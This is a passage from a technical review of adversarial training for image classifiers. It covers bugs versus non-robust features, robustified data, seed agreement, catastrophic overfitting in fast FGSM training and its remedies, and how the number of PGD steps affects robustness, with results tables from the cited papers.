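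At 8/255, the same calculation gives bugs on almost no images for the standard network and on about 10% for the adversarially trained one. The standard network almost certainly still has the blind spots that smaller attacks exploited. But a targeted attack keeps pushing the network towards the target class after the label has changed, so at 8/255 it also manipulates features on images where a bug would have been enough. The shares therefore reflect what PGD did to the images and are a poor measure of how many flaws a network has.

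The row for 8/255 is the most relevant to reliance because the network trained against that budget. PGD still fools the network on about 26% of test images, and 63.4% of those attacks score at least 0.10. So on up to one image in six, a perturbation within the training budget fools the network and also influences the networks from other seeds. Some of these images may simply be difficult, since a feature that withstands the attack on average can still fail on an image where it is faint. But the result is difficult to reconcile with the complete removal of non-robust features.

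On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 involved fewer bugs. The share below 0.10 was 9.4% at 8/255 and 1.3% at 32/255, where accuracy was also 1.3%.

### How large a change the features withstand

PGD makes larger perturbations than necessary, so Crawford and colleagues also estimated the smallest perturbation that manipulates a network's features. They used a fast minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The search follows the gradients of the networks trained from other seeds and stops when the original network's prediction changes. A perturbation found this way cannot exploit a flaw unique to the original network.

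| Network | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L2 | SVHN, L-infinity | SVHN, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.013 | 0.38 | 0.021 | 0.65 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.051 | 1.61 | 0.045 | 1.03 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raises the average L-infinity change needed for a successful attack from about 3 levels to 13, on a scale from 0 to 255. This is well above the training budget of 8, so on a typical image the attacker can no longer manipulate the features within that budget. But 13 levels is still only about 5% of the range, and the change needed varies widely between images. For the adversarially trained network, the spread is ±0.024 around the mean of 0.051, so a change below 8/255 (0.031) must be enough on a fair minority of images. On SVHN, adversarial training only roughly doubles the L-infinity change and raises the L2 change by less than 60%.

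If an attacker can overturn a feature by changing each pixel by up to 13 levels, but not by up to 8, the feature is robust at 8/255 and non-robust at 16/255. Adversarial training at 8/255 does not penalize a network for using such a feature, which may be one of the best predictors left.

The same method shows that accuracy under attack can rise while the features stay as fragile as before. Crawford and colleagues noticed that bugs lie in sharp dips of the loss. When they made small random changes to an attacked image, the loss for the target label rose steeply if the attack was a bug, and only as gently as it does around a natural image if the attack had manipulated features. This led them to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that perturbs the network's weights $w$ and leaves the images alone:

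$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(w+v, x, y)\Big].$$

Here $v$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. This training favours weights whose neighbouring weights also have a low loss. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues noted that SAM gives some robustness to small attacks without lowering clean accuracy. They suggested that SAM, like adversarial training, leads networks to learn more robust features.

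Crawford and colleagues found the same gain in robustness. At 1/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 66.5% with standard training to 79.1% with SAM, and the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.05 fell from 51.4% to 9.2%. But the average change needed to manipulate the features was 0.013 both with and without SAM. On SVHN, it was slightly smaller with SAM (0.019) than without (0.021). SAM therefore seems to have removed bugs without affecting the features. Its benefit on CIFAR-10 had almost disappeared by 3/255, where accuracy was 7.5%, compared with 3.7% for standard training.

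### Fragile features return from robust data

Crawford and colleagues then applied their measure to robustified data, which they rebuilt with their own adversarially trained network. A ResNet-50 given standard training on these images reached 84.5% clean accuracy and 2.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The adversarially trained network that supplied the features reached 61.6% under the same attack.

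These figures are much worse than the 48.20% and 21.85% reported by Ilyas and colleagues, but the attacks differ in norm and size. They trained and tested with L2 budgets of at most 0.5. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times as large. At 3/255, where the maximum L2 length is about 0.65, the network of Crawford and colleagues had 42.2% accuracy. The two sets of results are therefore broadly compatible, and both show that robustified data give real robustness to small attacks and much less to larger ones.

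If bugs caused the gap, most successful attacks on the new network should have low scores. At 8/255, only 9.6% scored below 0.10, which alone is weak evidence against bugs because nearly all attacks of this size on a standard network also have high scores. The stronger evidence is that at 3/255, about 60% of successful attacks scored at least 0.10, and these fooled the new network on a quarter of all test images. At the same budget, attacks of every kind together fooled the adversarially trained network on fewer than 5% of images. So even without bugs, the new network would be far more vulnerable than the one it learned from.

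High scores could also arise because natural images differ from the rebuilt ones, as the figures from Ilyas and colleagues show. Natural images might therefore lie close to the new network's decision boundary, where small changes would alter how every network trained on the same data classifies them. Crawford and colleagues have other evidence that avoids this problem. They rebuilt the training set again, using the new network instead of the adversarially trained one. The resulting images looked like their random starting images, as they do when a standard network guides the search. Faint changes were therefore enough to give the new network the activations that another picture produces in it, as we would expect if it uses non-robust features. However, this comparison relies on looking at sample images, and Crawford and colleagues give no numerical measure of it.

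They conclude that robustified data still contain non-robust features, and that Li and colleagues were wrong to see the gap as proof that robust features are insufficient. They attribute the gap to trying to put a robust network's features into a dataset and expecting standard training to use them in the same way.

### Robust features with non-robust parts

Crawford and colleagues argue that non-robust features survive a procedure that copies only a robust network's activations because robust features can be made of useful non-robust ones. To see how, suppose that 16 pixels each have a mean of $0.1y$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label, and that an attacker can change the input by at most 0.25 in L2 norm. The attacker can move any one pixel's mean to $-0.15y$, so each pixel is a non-robust feature. The average of all 16 moves by at most $0.25/\sqrt{16} = 0.0625$, which leaves a mean of at least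 $0.0375y$, so the average is a robust feature.

Adversarial training favours spreading a network's weight over all 16 pixels. A rebuilt image that matches the network's average must contain the label's pattern in some of the pixels, and usually in many. Standard training on such images can produce a new network that relies on only a few of these pixels, because each one predicts the label and no attack penalises relying on so few. Such a network is fragile even though it learned from a robust feature.

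In this calculation, the adversarially trained network gives weight to 16 non-robust pixels, but its output depends only on their average, which is robust. This makes it harder to say whether the network relies on non-robust features. Adversarial training can remove non-robust features in the sense of making a network less fragile, even if the network still uses every pixel.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, looked for this kind of entanglement in trained networks. They proposed that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of patterns that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to unrelated artefacts of the dataset. To test this, they trained networks on the two kinds of relabelled images, in which only the perturbations are useful for predicting the label. They then measured these networks' accuracy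 on images rebuilt with adversarially trained networks, in which only robust features should be predictive. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, accuracy should be no better than chance.

On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random labels scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on test images rebuilt with networks of varying robustness, where chance is 10%. Robust features can leak into random-label data, so Springer and colleagues used networks trained with fixed labels as a control, which scored 11.1% to 14.3%. On a nine-class, small-image version of ImageNet, where chance is 11.1%, the control scored 21.8% to 24.4%. The evidence for entanglement is clear on the ImageNet images but slight on CIFAR-10.

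Springer and colleagues assume that their rebuilt test images contain no separate non-robust features. If Crawford and colleagues are right, that assumption is false, and the networks may have recognised non-robust features that the rebuilding left in. Both explanations imply that images rebuilt to match a robust network contain something a non-robust network can use.

The reverse test gives better evidence of what adversarial training removes. Springer and colleagues used a standard network to rebuild CIFAR-10 test images, then tested an adversarially trained network (L2 budget 0.5) on them. It scored 9.93%, which is chance. A standard network scored 58.3% on the same images, and 69.2% on images rebuilt with a robust network of budget 0.5. The robust network therefore got nothing from the patterns that the standard network responds to, although the standard network could use those that the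 robust network responds to.

Each of those test images also shows most of its random starting picture, so the faint patterns compete with a clearly visible object of another class. The result shows only that reliance on the patterns has become too weak to decide the answer, since an adversarially trained network could give them a little weight and still classify every image by the object. The result also doesn't hold for the ImageNet images, where the adversarially trained network scored 44.1% and the standard one 51.9%. Either the adversarially trained network still used many of the same features as the standard one, or the standard network had put visible features into the rebuilt images.

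Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, found a similar asymmetry across many architectures. They rebuilt images with one network and showed them to another, which tests only the features that the first network uses. Robust networks of different architectures became more alike as their robustness increased, and their representations overlapped asymmetrically with those of non-robust networks. They call the two sets of representations "highly entangled". According to *a better index of similarity*, a post that introduces the method, making one architecture more robust increases its similarity to every other architecture at any level of robustness. This would make sense if robust networks keep a subset of the patterns that standard networks use, or combine those patterns in a particular way.

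### Do networks from different seeds learn the same features?

The scores of Crawford and colleagues depend on networks from different seeds learning the same features. If one network has learned a real pattern that the other four missed, an attack on that pattern does not affect the others and counts as a bug. Conversely, if the architecture or training procedure gives all five networks the same weakness, an attack that exploits it counts as manipulating a feature of the data.

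Crawford and colleagues cite *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) for support. Somepalli and colleagues took three CIFAR-10 images at a time, sampled 2,500 points on the plane through them, and checked how often two training runs assigned the same class to a point. Two runs of a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, agreed on 83.74% of points. Two runs of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, agreed on 75.13%. Convolutional networks, which Crawford and colleagues used, are therefore a favourable case for agreement between runs.

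However, these planes run between whole images, and Somepalli and colleagues avoided the adversarial directions that earlier work had plotted. Networks could agree on most blends of a frog and a car and still differ in the fragile patterns they use. The experiments also raise a doubt about the SAM results, because SAM increased the agreement between ResNet-18 runs to 87.22%. If SAM makes networks more alike, attacks will transfer between them more often, and fewer will count as bugs even if the attacks have not changed. Greater agreement would not explain why accuracy at 1/255 rose by more than 12 points, so SAM probably removed some real weakness.

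Attack transfer tests the assumption more directly. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 architectures by how well attacks on one fool another. Changing the random initialisation or the training settings affected this similarity less than changing the architecture. This supports using networks from other seeds, but it doesn't show that those networks are similar in absolute terms.

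Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found more disagreement between networks. Most attacks that transferred led both networks to the same wrong class. But with a one-step targeted attack on STL-10, another ten-class image dataset, two networks predicted different wrong classes about 20% of the time, even when they had the same architecture and initial weights and differed only in the randomness of training. Waseda and colleagues attribute this to networks using the same non-robust features differently. For example, an attack on an image of a cat might add both dog and frog patterns, and one network may give more weight to the dog patterns and the other to the frog patterns.

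Such cases have little effect on Crawford and colleagues' measure, which counts any change in the other networks' output, whichever class it favours. The measure fails when the other networks do not respond at all. Waseda's explanation suggests that this also happens, since a network that gives a pattern slightly less weight may keep its original answer. The shares of bugs in the table therefore probably include some attacks on real features.

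Ideally, the assumption would hold equally well for the standard and adversarially trained networks being compared. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 with two random seeds each, and measured the extent to which one network ignores the same changes to an image as another. Adversarial training increased this overlap, even between different architectures. This suggests that adversarially trained networks satisfy the assumption better than standard ones.

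In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) compared pairs of equally robust networks and found that the networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less as robustness increased. Their internal representations became more alike on ImageNet, but most measures of this similarity showed no significant trend on CIFAR-10. On rebuilt images, which contain mainly the features that one network uses, agreement between predictions rose with robustness on both datasets. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement on ImageNet to the final classification layer. When they trained a new final layer for each robust network, most pairs agreed more often than they had with their original layers.

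Robust networks may therefore share features and still turn them into different answers. Crawford and colleagues' measure uses those answers, but it compares the same four networks before and after the attack, so a constant disagreement would not affect it. They acknowledge that the assumption will fail for some architectures and datasets, especially where performance varies a lot between training runs. They also acknowledge that bugs and feature manipulations probably lie on a continuum. Still, the measure is consistent with their replication of Nakkiran's experiment, in which a new network learned almost nothing from perturbations that did not transfer.

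The exact share of bugs is the least certain of their results, because it depends on both this assumption and the cut-off. It is more certain that features withstand larger changes after adversarial training, since PGD aimed directly at each network gives similar results without using other seeds. The standard network's accuracy falls from 66.5% at 1/255 to 3.7% at 3/255. The adversarially trained network's accuracy is still 83.2% at 3/255, and falls from 61.6% at 8/255 to 14.2% at 16/255.

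## How can a model defeat its training attack and keep its non-robust features?

A model can defeat its training attack and keep its non-robust features by learning to respond to inputs in a way that makes the attack produce ineffective perturbations. This is easier with FGSM, which takes a single step, than with PGD, which takes several and can change direction between them. Some networks trained against FGSM classify most FGSM images correctly, but PGD with the same perturbation limit fools them on every image.

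### Perturbations that give away the label

An attack can make images easier to classify, an effect that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) called label leaking in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained a large convolutional network on ImageNet, replacing half the images in each batch with attacked versions. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images attacked with a budget of 8/255.

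FGSM needs the true label to compute its gradient, and it shifts almost every pixel value by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. Kurakin and colleagues believe that the network learns to recognise this simple, predictable change and infers the label from it. To test this, they replaced FGSM with a single step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, which does not require the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones. The leak also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

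The refitted linear classifier described earlier also learned the label from a perturbation, but only because the attack stayed fixed. In a network, even a fresh FGSM step can fail, because the gradient may change before the step ends. Suppose that moving an image by a fraction $t$ of the FGSM perturbation gives the margin

$$m(t) = 1 - 6t(1-t), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where a positive margin means a correct answer. At $t=0$ the margin is 1 and falling steeply, so FGSM takes the full step to $t=1$, where the margin is 1 again. Halfway there, the margin is $-0.5$ and the network is wrong. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget reaches this point in two steps and stays there, because the slope is zero. If the curve instead rose to 3 at $t=1$, the attacked image would be easier to classify than the clean one, as in label leaking.

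A network can remain vulnerable even when its training perturbations contain no clue to the true label. The network trained on single steps towards the least likely class scored 73.9% against that one-step attack at a budget of 16/255. Against a multi-step version of the attack, it scored 1.5%, barely above the 0.7% of a network with standard training.

### A sudden collapse during training

Researchers kept returning to one-step training because it takes little compute. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM in about 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for seven-step PGD. At a budget of 8/255, a network trained with plain FGSM had 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. Starting each FGSM attack at a random point within the budget raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%. Lengthening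 the step slightly, to 10/255, raised it to 46.06%, not far below the 50.69% from PGD training, but a step of 16/255 lowered it to zero again.

The networks that scored zero first became fairly robust, then lost all their robustness within a couple of epochs. Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. Unlike ordinary overfitting, where a network still does well on its training images, it reduces accuracy under PGD to zero on the training images too, so the network has overfitted to the attack. Wong and colleagues could detect the collapse by running five PGD steps on a single training batch. By stopping training in time, they kept 38.86% accuracy under PGD even when training with plain FGSM.

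*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records the same event in another run on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so the one-step attack had approximated the stronger one well.

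Wong and colleagues had suggested that FGSM fails because it moves every pixel value to the edge of its allowed range, so that the network never sees smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD and then pushing each of its perturbations to the edge in the same way. Training on these gave 50.64% robustness, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, which rules out the explanation. They attribute the collapse to a loss that stops being approximately linear around each image, and they measure this with gradient alignment:

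$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is random noise within the budget. The value is 1 if the gradient has the same direction everywhere in the allowed region, in which case FGSM finds the worst perturbation. A value near 0 means that the gradient at the clean image gives almost no information about the gradient nearby. Alignment dropped sharply at the collapse. The problem does not require a deep network, since even one filter in a single-layer convolutional network can make the loss strongly non-linear.

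*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, November 2026) followed the collapse at a much finer timescale. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, and the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network tended to lose robustness first on the images with the smallest margins, and a separately trained network lost it in a similar order.

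Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust through the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% or more of the robustness. The training loss is therefore nearly the same for a robust network and a collapsed one, so minimizing it does little to restore robustness.

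### A pattern planted in every image

The rise in clean accuracy suggests that a collapsed network goes back to fragile features that adversarial training had suppressed. To check this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a known feature to CIFAR-10. They gave each class its own pattern $v(y)$, a coarse arrangement of $+1$ and $-1$ values, and added it to every image of that class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y).$$

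The strength of the added patterns, $\beta$, is on the same scale as the attack budget. Networks were trained with FGSM on the images with these patterns and tested with 50-step PGD. At a budget of 6/255, FGSM training does not collapse on the original images, but with the patterns added, the outcome depended on $\beta$.

| Pattern strength | What the final network uses | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
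| 2/255, well below the budget | Image content | About the same as without patterns |
| 8/255, close to the budget | Pattern only | 0% |
| 20/255, well above the budget | Pattern only | Almost perfect |

A weak pattern is useless under attack, and the network ignores it. A very strong pattern is enough by itself for robust classification. Training collapses at intermediate strengths, where the pattern predicts the label perfectly on clean images but cannot withstand the attack unless the network also uses the image content. A budget of 4/255 gave the same three outcomes. At 8/255, training collapsed for most pattern strengths, as it does on unmodified CIFAR-10.

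Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also caused a collapse with random patterns, with a larger network and on four other datasets. With L2 attacks, they caused a collapse at a budget of 1.5 but not at 1.

A pattern of strength 8/255 fails against a budget of only 6/255 because natural images already contain some of each pattern by chance. Suppose two classes have patterns $+u$ and $-u$ added at strength $\beta$, where $u$ has length 1, and the original images vary by up to $\gamma$ along $u$. A linear classifier that reads only the pattern then withstands L2 perturbations up to $\beta - \gamma$, so the pattern must have a strength of at least $\epsilon + \gamma$ to be enough by itself against a budget of $\epsilon$.

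"Non-robust" is a slightly loose term for the pattern. An attack with a budget of 6 levels lowers the average strength of an 8-level pattern only to 2. In a two-class version, the pattern would still correlate positively with the label, so it would count as robust under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. It is non-robust in the sense that a classifier using only the pattern fails on too many individual images.

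### Which features remain after the collapse

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested each network on three versions of the CIFAR-10 test set to find out which features it used. The first version had the correct patterns, the second had none, and the third had shuffled patterns, so that every cat, for example, carried the pattern of another class. A network that uses only the image content should be equally accurate on all three. If it uses only the patterns, its accuracy should be high with the correct patterns, at chance without patterns, and near zero with shuffled ones.

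With patterns of 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, standard training produced a network of the second kind. PGD training produced one that used both sources of information. It did best with the correct patterns, but was still better than chance on images with no patterns or shuffled ones.

FGSM training initially gave similar results to PGD training. Around epoch 8 it collapsed, and from then on the network behaved like the one with standard training. Accuracy dropped on the original images and on those with shuffled patterns, but stayed high on clean images with the correct patterns. The network had stopped using the image content and was relying on the pattern alone. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the original image classes from the activations of the network's last hidden layer. Their accuracy had been rising before the collapse and began to fall after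 it, so the network was also losing its representation of the image content.

Wei and colleagues found something similar without planted patterns. They measured how much a network uses features shared between classes. The measure fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, compared with 9.0 at the end of the PGD training described earlier, where robustness declined gradually. They conclude that the network had almost completely forgotten the shared features.

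Before the collapse, FGSM perturbations partly followed the planted patterns, as expected if the attack targets the features the network uses. Afterwards, they matched the patterns no better than random vectors, although the network relied on the patterns more than ever. PGD still fooled the network, but its perturbations no longer followed the patterns either. Even a successful attack can therefore fail to show which fragile feature a network depends on.

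### How rising curvature disables the attack

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the collapse to how networks combine features. To withstand the attack, the network has to combine the easy pattern with image content that is harder to learn. This requires a more non-linear function, which makes the loss more curved around each image. Once the loss is curved enough, the FGSM step no longer produces a harmful perturbation. The network is then effectively training on clean images, which it can classify using the easy pattern alone.

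The curvature of the loss is how fast its gradient can change as the image changes, measured here by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. Curvature rose steeply in the first epochs of both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off with PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step and so can still find high-loss images when the loss is curved. Training on those images penalises the curvature. With FGSM, curvature rose sharply again around epoch 8 and ended about 100 times higher.

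If combining features causes the curvature, training should not collapse when there is nothing to combine. To test this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed everything along any of the patterns from each image before adding the pattern for its class. A pattern stronger than the budget was then robust by itself. The networks used only the pattern when it was stronger than the budget and only the image content when the pattern was weaker. Curvature stayed low, and training did not collapse in any setting they tried.

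They also prove that some tasks require this kind of combination. In their example, whether one coordinate is above or below a threshold perfectly predicts the label on clean inputs. On half of the inputs, the coordinate is at least $2\epsilon$ from the threshold, so an attack cannot push it across. On the other half, it is within $\epsilon$, and a robust classifier must instead check whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. That rule gives the correct label on these inputs and the wrong label on the others, so the classifier has to use the coordinate to decide when to apply the rule. A linear classifier is enough for clean inputs, but no linear classifier can solve this task robustly.

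A similar collapse seems to occur on natural images. On unmodified CIFAR-10 at 8/255, curvature again rose early in both kinds of training but became extremely large only with FGSM. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then used a low-pass filter to remove the images' finest detail, since CIFAR-10 has many non-robust features at high frequencies.

| Budget and images | FGSM training: clean | FGSM training: under PGD | PGD training: clean | PGD training: under PGD |
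|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, original | 85.6% | 0.0% | 80.9% | 50.6% |
| 8/255, low-pass | 81.1% | 47.0% | 80.3% | 49.7% |
| 16/255, original | 76.3% | 0.0% | 68.0% | 29.2% |
| 16/255, low-pass | 78.6% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 28.4% |

Filtering the data prevented the collapse at 8/255, with no change to the attack or the network, which is good evidence that the features in the data matter. At 16/255, no amount of filtering helped. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that some features that are robust at 8/255 become fragile at 16/255, so the filter no longer removes all the features that cause the collapse. This is plausible, but they did not identify those features, so the case is weaker for natural images than for planted patterns.

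On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the planted patterns caused a failure that was harder to detect. After FGSM training at 4/255 collapsed, even 50-step PGD could not find harmful perturbations, although the stronger AutoAttack suite did. The extreme curvature had apparently made PGD ineffective too, a case of gradient masking. Pan saw a milder version on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86% as accuracy under ten steps collapsed.

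### Shortcuts in the early layers

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, examined which layers change when a model's robustness collapses. They trained on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 using FGSM with a random start, and measured how much small random changes to each layer's weights affected the loss. The early layers were the least sensitive before the collapse, but they were the first to become sensitive as robustness fell, and they ended up the most sensitive. The largest singular values of their filters, which measure how strongly a filter can amplify its input, nearly tripled.

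Lin and colleagues propose that a few large weights in these layers form "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which resist FGSM without making the network robust. They tested this by deleting weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network. Deleting small weights made almost no difference. Deleting the largest 10% cut accuracy under FGSM from about 26% to about 4% and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Deleting large weights from late layers had less effect.

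The drop under FGSM supports their account, because it shows that the resistance to FGSM depends on a small set of weights. The recovery under PGD is much weaker evidence. A network that gave every image the same label would score 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack, so an accuracy of 2.65% does not show that the network still had robust features while it relied on the shortcut.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compared the shortcut to a backdoor, a hidden response to a planted trigger. They suggest that FGSM perturbations contain a faint trigger for each class, which the network learns to recognise. To test this, they penalised perturbations that resembled the running average for their class. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM training with a random start ended with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM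 and 0.00% under ten-step PGD. With the penalty, the figures were 44.15% and 33.99%.

This account is close to the explanation for label leaking, but the evidence for it is indirect, because a penalty that changes the perturbations might prevent the collapse for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues also found that perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart before the collapse but overlapped completely afterwards. The collapsed network was less accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones (76.62% against 80.80%), whereas label leaking had made attacked images easier to classify. These results fit better with an attack whose perturbations no longer point in a useful direction than with one that reveals the label, though a faint trigger could still contribute.

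### Remedies and their limits

Most remedies either change the attack or keep the loss smooth enough for a one-step attack to work. The simplest is the random start, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it only moved the collapse from budgets above 6/255 to budgets above 9/255. They argue that it helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and curvature matters less over a shorter step. At a budget of 8/255, FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

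But shorter perturbations cannot be the whole explanation. N-FGSM adds noise of up to twice the budget without clipping the result. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out that it prevents the collapse even though its perturbations are larger.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when gradient alignment is low. It acts directly on the non-linearity but needs extra gradient computations. Lin and colleagues instead perturb the network's weights during training, most strongly in the early layers, so that the network cannot learn a stable shortcut. They compared these remedies on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack.

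| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 11.0 |
| FGSM with random start | 42.88% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 11.0 |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 30.25% | 18.58% | 0.00% | 11.0 |
| GradAlign | 44.76% | 29.88% | 19.07% | 6.71% | 36.1 |
| N-FGSM with weight perturbation | 44.97% | 30.60% | 19.55% | 8.85% | 11.8 |
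| PGD, ten steps | 46.37% | 33.13% | 21.98% | 10.88% | 59.1 |

At perturbation sizes up to 16/255, the best one-step methods come within about three points of PGD training with a fifth of the compute. At 32/255, every one-step method scores below the 10% that a network would get by always giving the same answer.

GradAlign may also be less reliable than the table suggests, since Zhao and colleagues report that it collapsed in all three of their runs at 16/255. On the images with planted patterns, GradAlign and N-FGSM both prevented the collapse and reduced curvature. But the network needed more smoothing as the patterns became more predictive, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had to use stronger settings, which lowered clean accuracy.

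Other methods change the step's size or starting point. *SORA* (2026) surveys several of them. One sets the step for each image by comparing the initial noise with the gradient's direction, and others start each attack from perturbations saved earlier in training.

Recent work has focused more on the loss and the weights. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replace the adversarial loss with an upper bound. If $z$ and $z'$ are the network's raw class scores for the clean and the attacked image, and $L$ is now the cross-entropy as a function of those scores, the bound is

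$$L(z) + (z'-z)\cdot\nabla L(z) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|z'-z\|_2^2.$$

The bound holds because the second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores is at most $1/2$ in every direction. You and Lee report that this loss makes existing one-step methods more robust and the loss surface smoother. The squared term penalises any large change in the scores, including one that makes the network more confident in the correct label, so it should discourage label leaking. But if the attack doesn't change the scores, $z'$ equals $z$ and only the clean loss remains, so minimising the bound no longer encourages robustness.

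Zhao and colleagues penalize weights that are far from the average magnitude in their layer, which fits Lin's finding that the shortcut depends on a few large weights. With this penalty, training at 16/255 stayed stable in all three runs and ended with 36.21% accuracy under ten-step PGD. An ordinary L2 penalty did not prevent the collapse, and clipping the large weights prevented it only some of the time.

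Pan's remedy allows the collapse to begin and then reverses it. After each epoch, the procedure measures robustness on a set of validation images with ten-step PGD and, if robustness has dropped by more than a threshold, resets the weights to their running average. Pan combines the reset with a loss that keeps the scores for clean and attacked images close together. On CIFAR-10, the reset reduced the share of runs that collapsed from half to none, and accuracy under AutoAttack reached 50.45%. On CIFAR-100, the method scored 27.15%, slightly better than the multi-step training it was compared with, using about half the computation. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training because, according to Pan, the weights keep drifting in a consistent direction and eventually shift the average too.

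## How do the steps and objective of the training attack change the robustness achieved?

At a fixed perturbation budget, training against more PGD steps makes a network more robust, but the gains are small after the first few steps. Changing the attack's objective typically shifts accuracy under attack by another one or two points. Differences are larger mainly when the attack is so weak that training fails. Most studies of these choices measure accuracy, not reliance on features, so a gain may mean that the network depends less on fragile features or only that it is harder to attack.

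### More steps, smaller gains

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained WRN-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, on CIFAR-10. They varied the training attack from 1 to 16 PGD steps at a budget of 8/255, and tested each network with a mix of strong attacks that used up to 200 steps and ten restarts. In the last column of the table, the training data also include 500,000 extra images that a standard classifier had labelled.

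| Steps | Step size (levels) | Total distance (levels) | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Under attack, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 14.3 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 28.6 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

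Without the extra images, accuracy under attack rises by 2.14 points when the training attack goes from four steps to eight, by 0.75 from eight to ten, and by 0.51 from ten to sixteen. The paper's text gives the first gain as 2.59, which doesn't match its table. Ten repeats of the ten-step run varied by ±0.23 points, so the last gain is only about twice that variation.

The extra steps may not explain all of the gain from four to eight, because the attack could also move further. PGD starts from a random point in an interval 16 levels wide. With four steps, a pixel value can move 10 levels in total, so it falls short of the far edge in 37.5% of cases even when the gradient never changes sign. With eight steps it can move 14.3 levels and falls short in about 11% of cases, and with ten or more steps it never does. Going from two steps to four leaves the total distance at 10 levels and raises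 accuracy under attack by only 0.16 points (1.56 with the extra images).

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, compared training with seven steps of 2 levels to training with two steps of 8 levels. Either attack could cover most of the interval. The resulting CIFAR-10 networks scored 47.2% and 46.2%, respectively, under 100-step PGD, and Wang and Zhang concluded that stronger training attacks may not make a network more robust. But the gap between the networks widened under stronger tests, from 0.1 points under FGSM to 1.0 under 100-step PGD, and a test as strong as Gowal's might have widened it further.

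Wang and Zhang suggested that robustness comes from small gradients. The squared length of the loss gradient averaged 395 on test images for a standard network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one. We would expect smaller gradients in a network that relies less on non-robust features, but gradient masking can also produce them.

### When a weak attack ruins training

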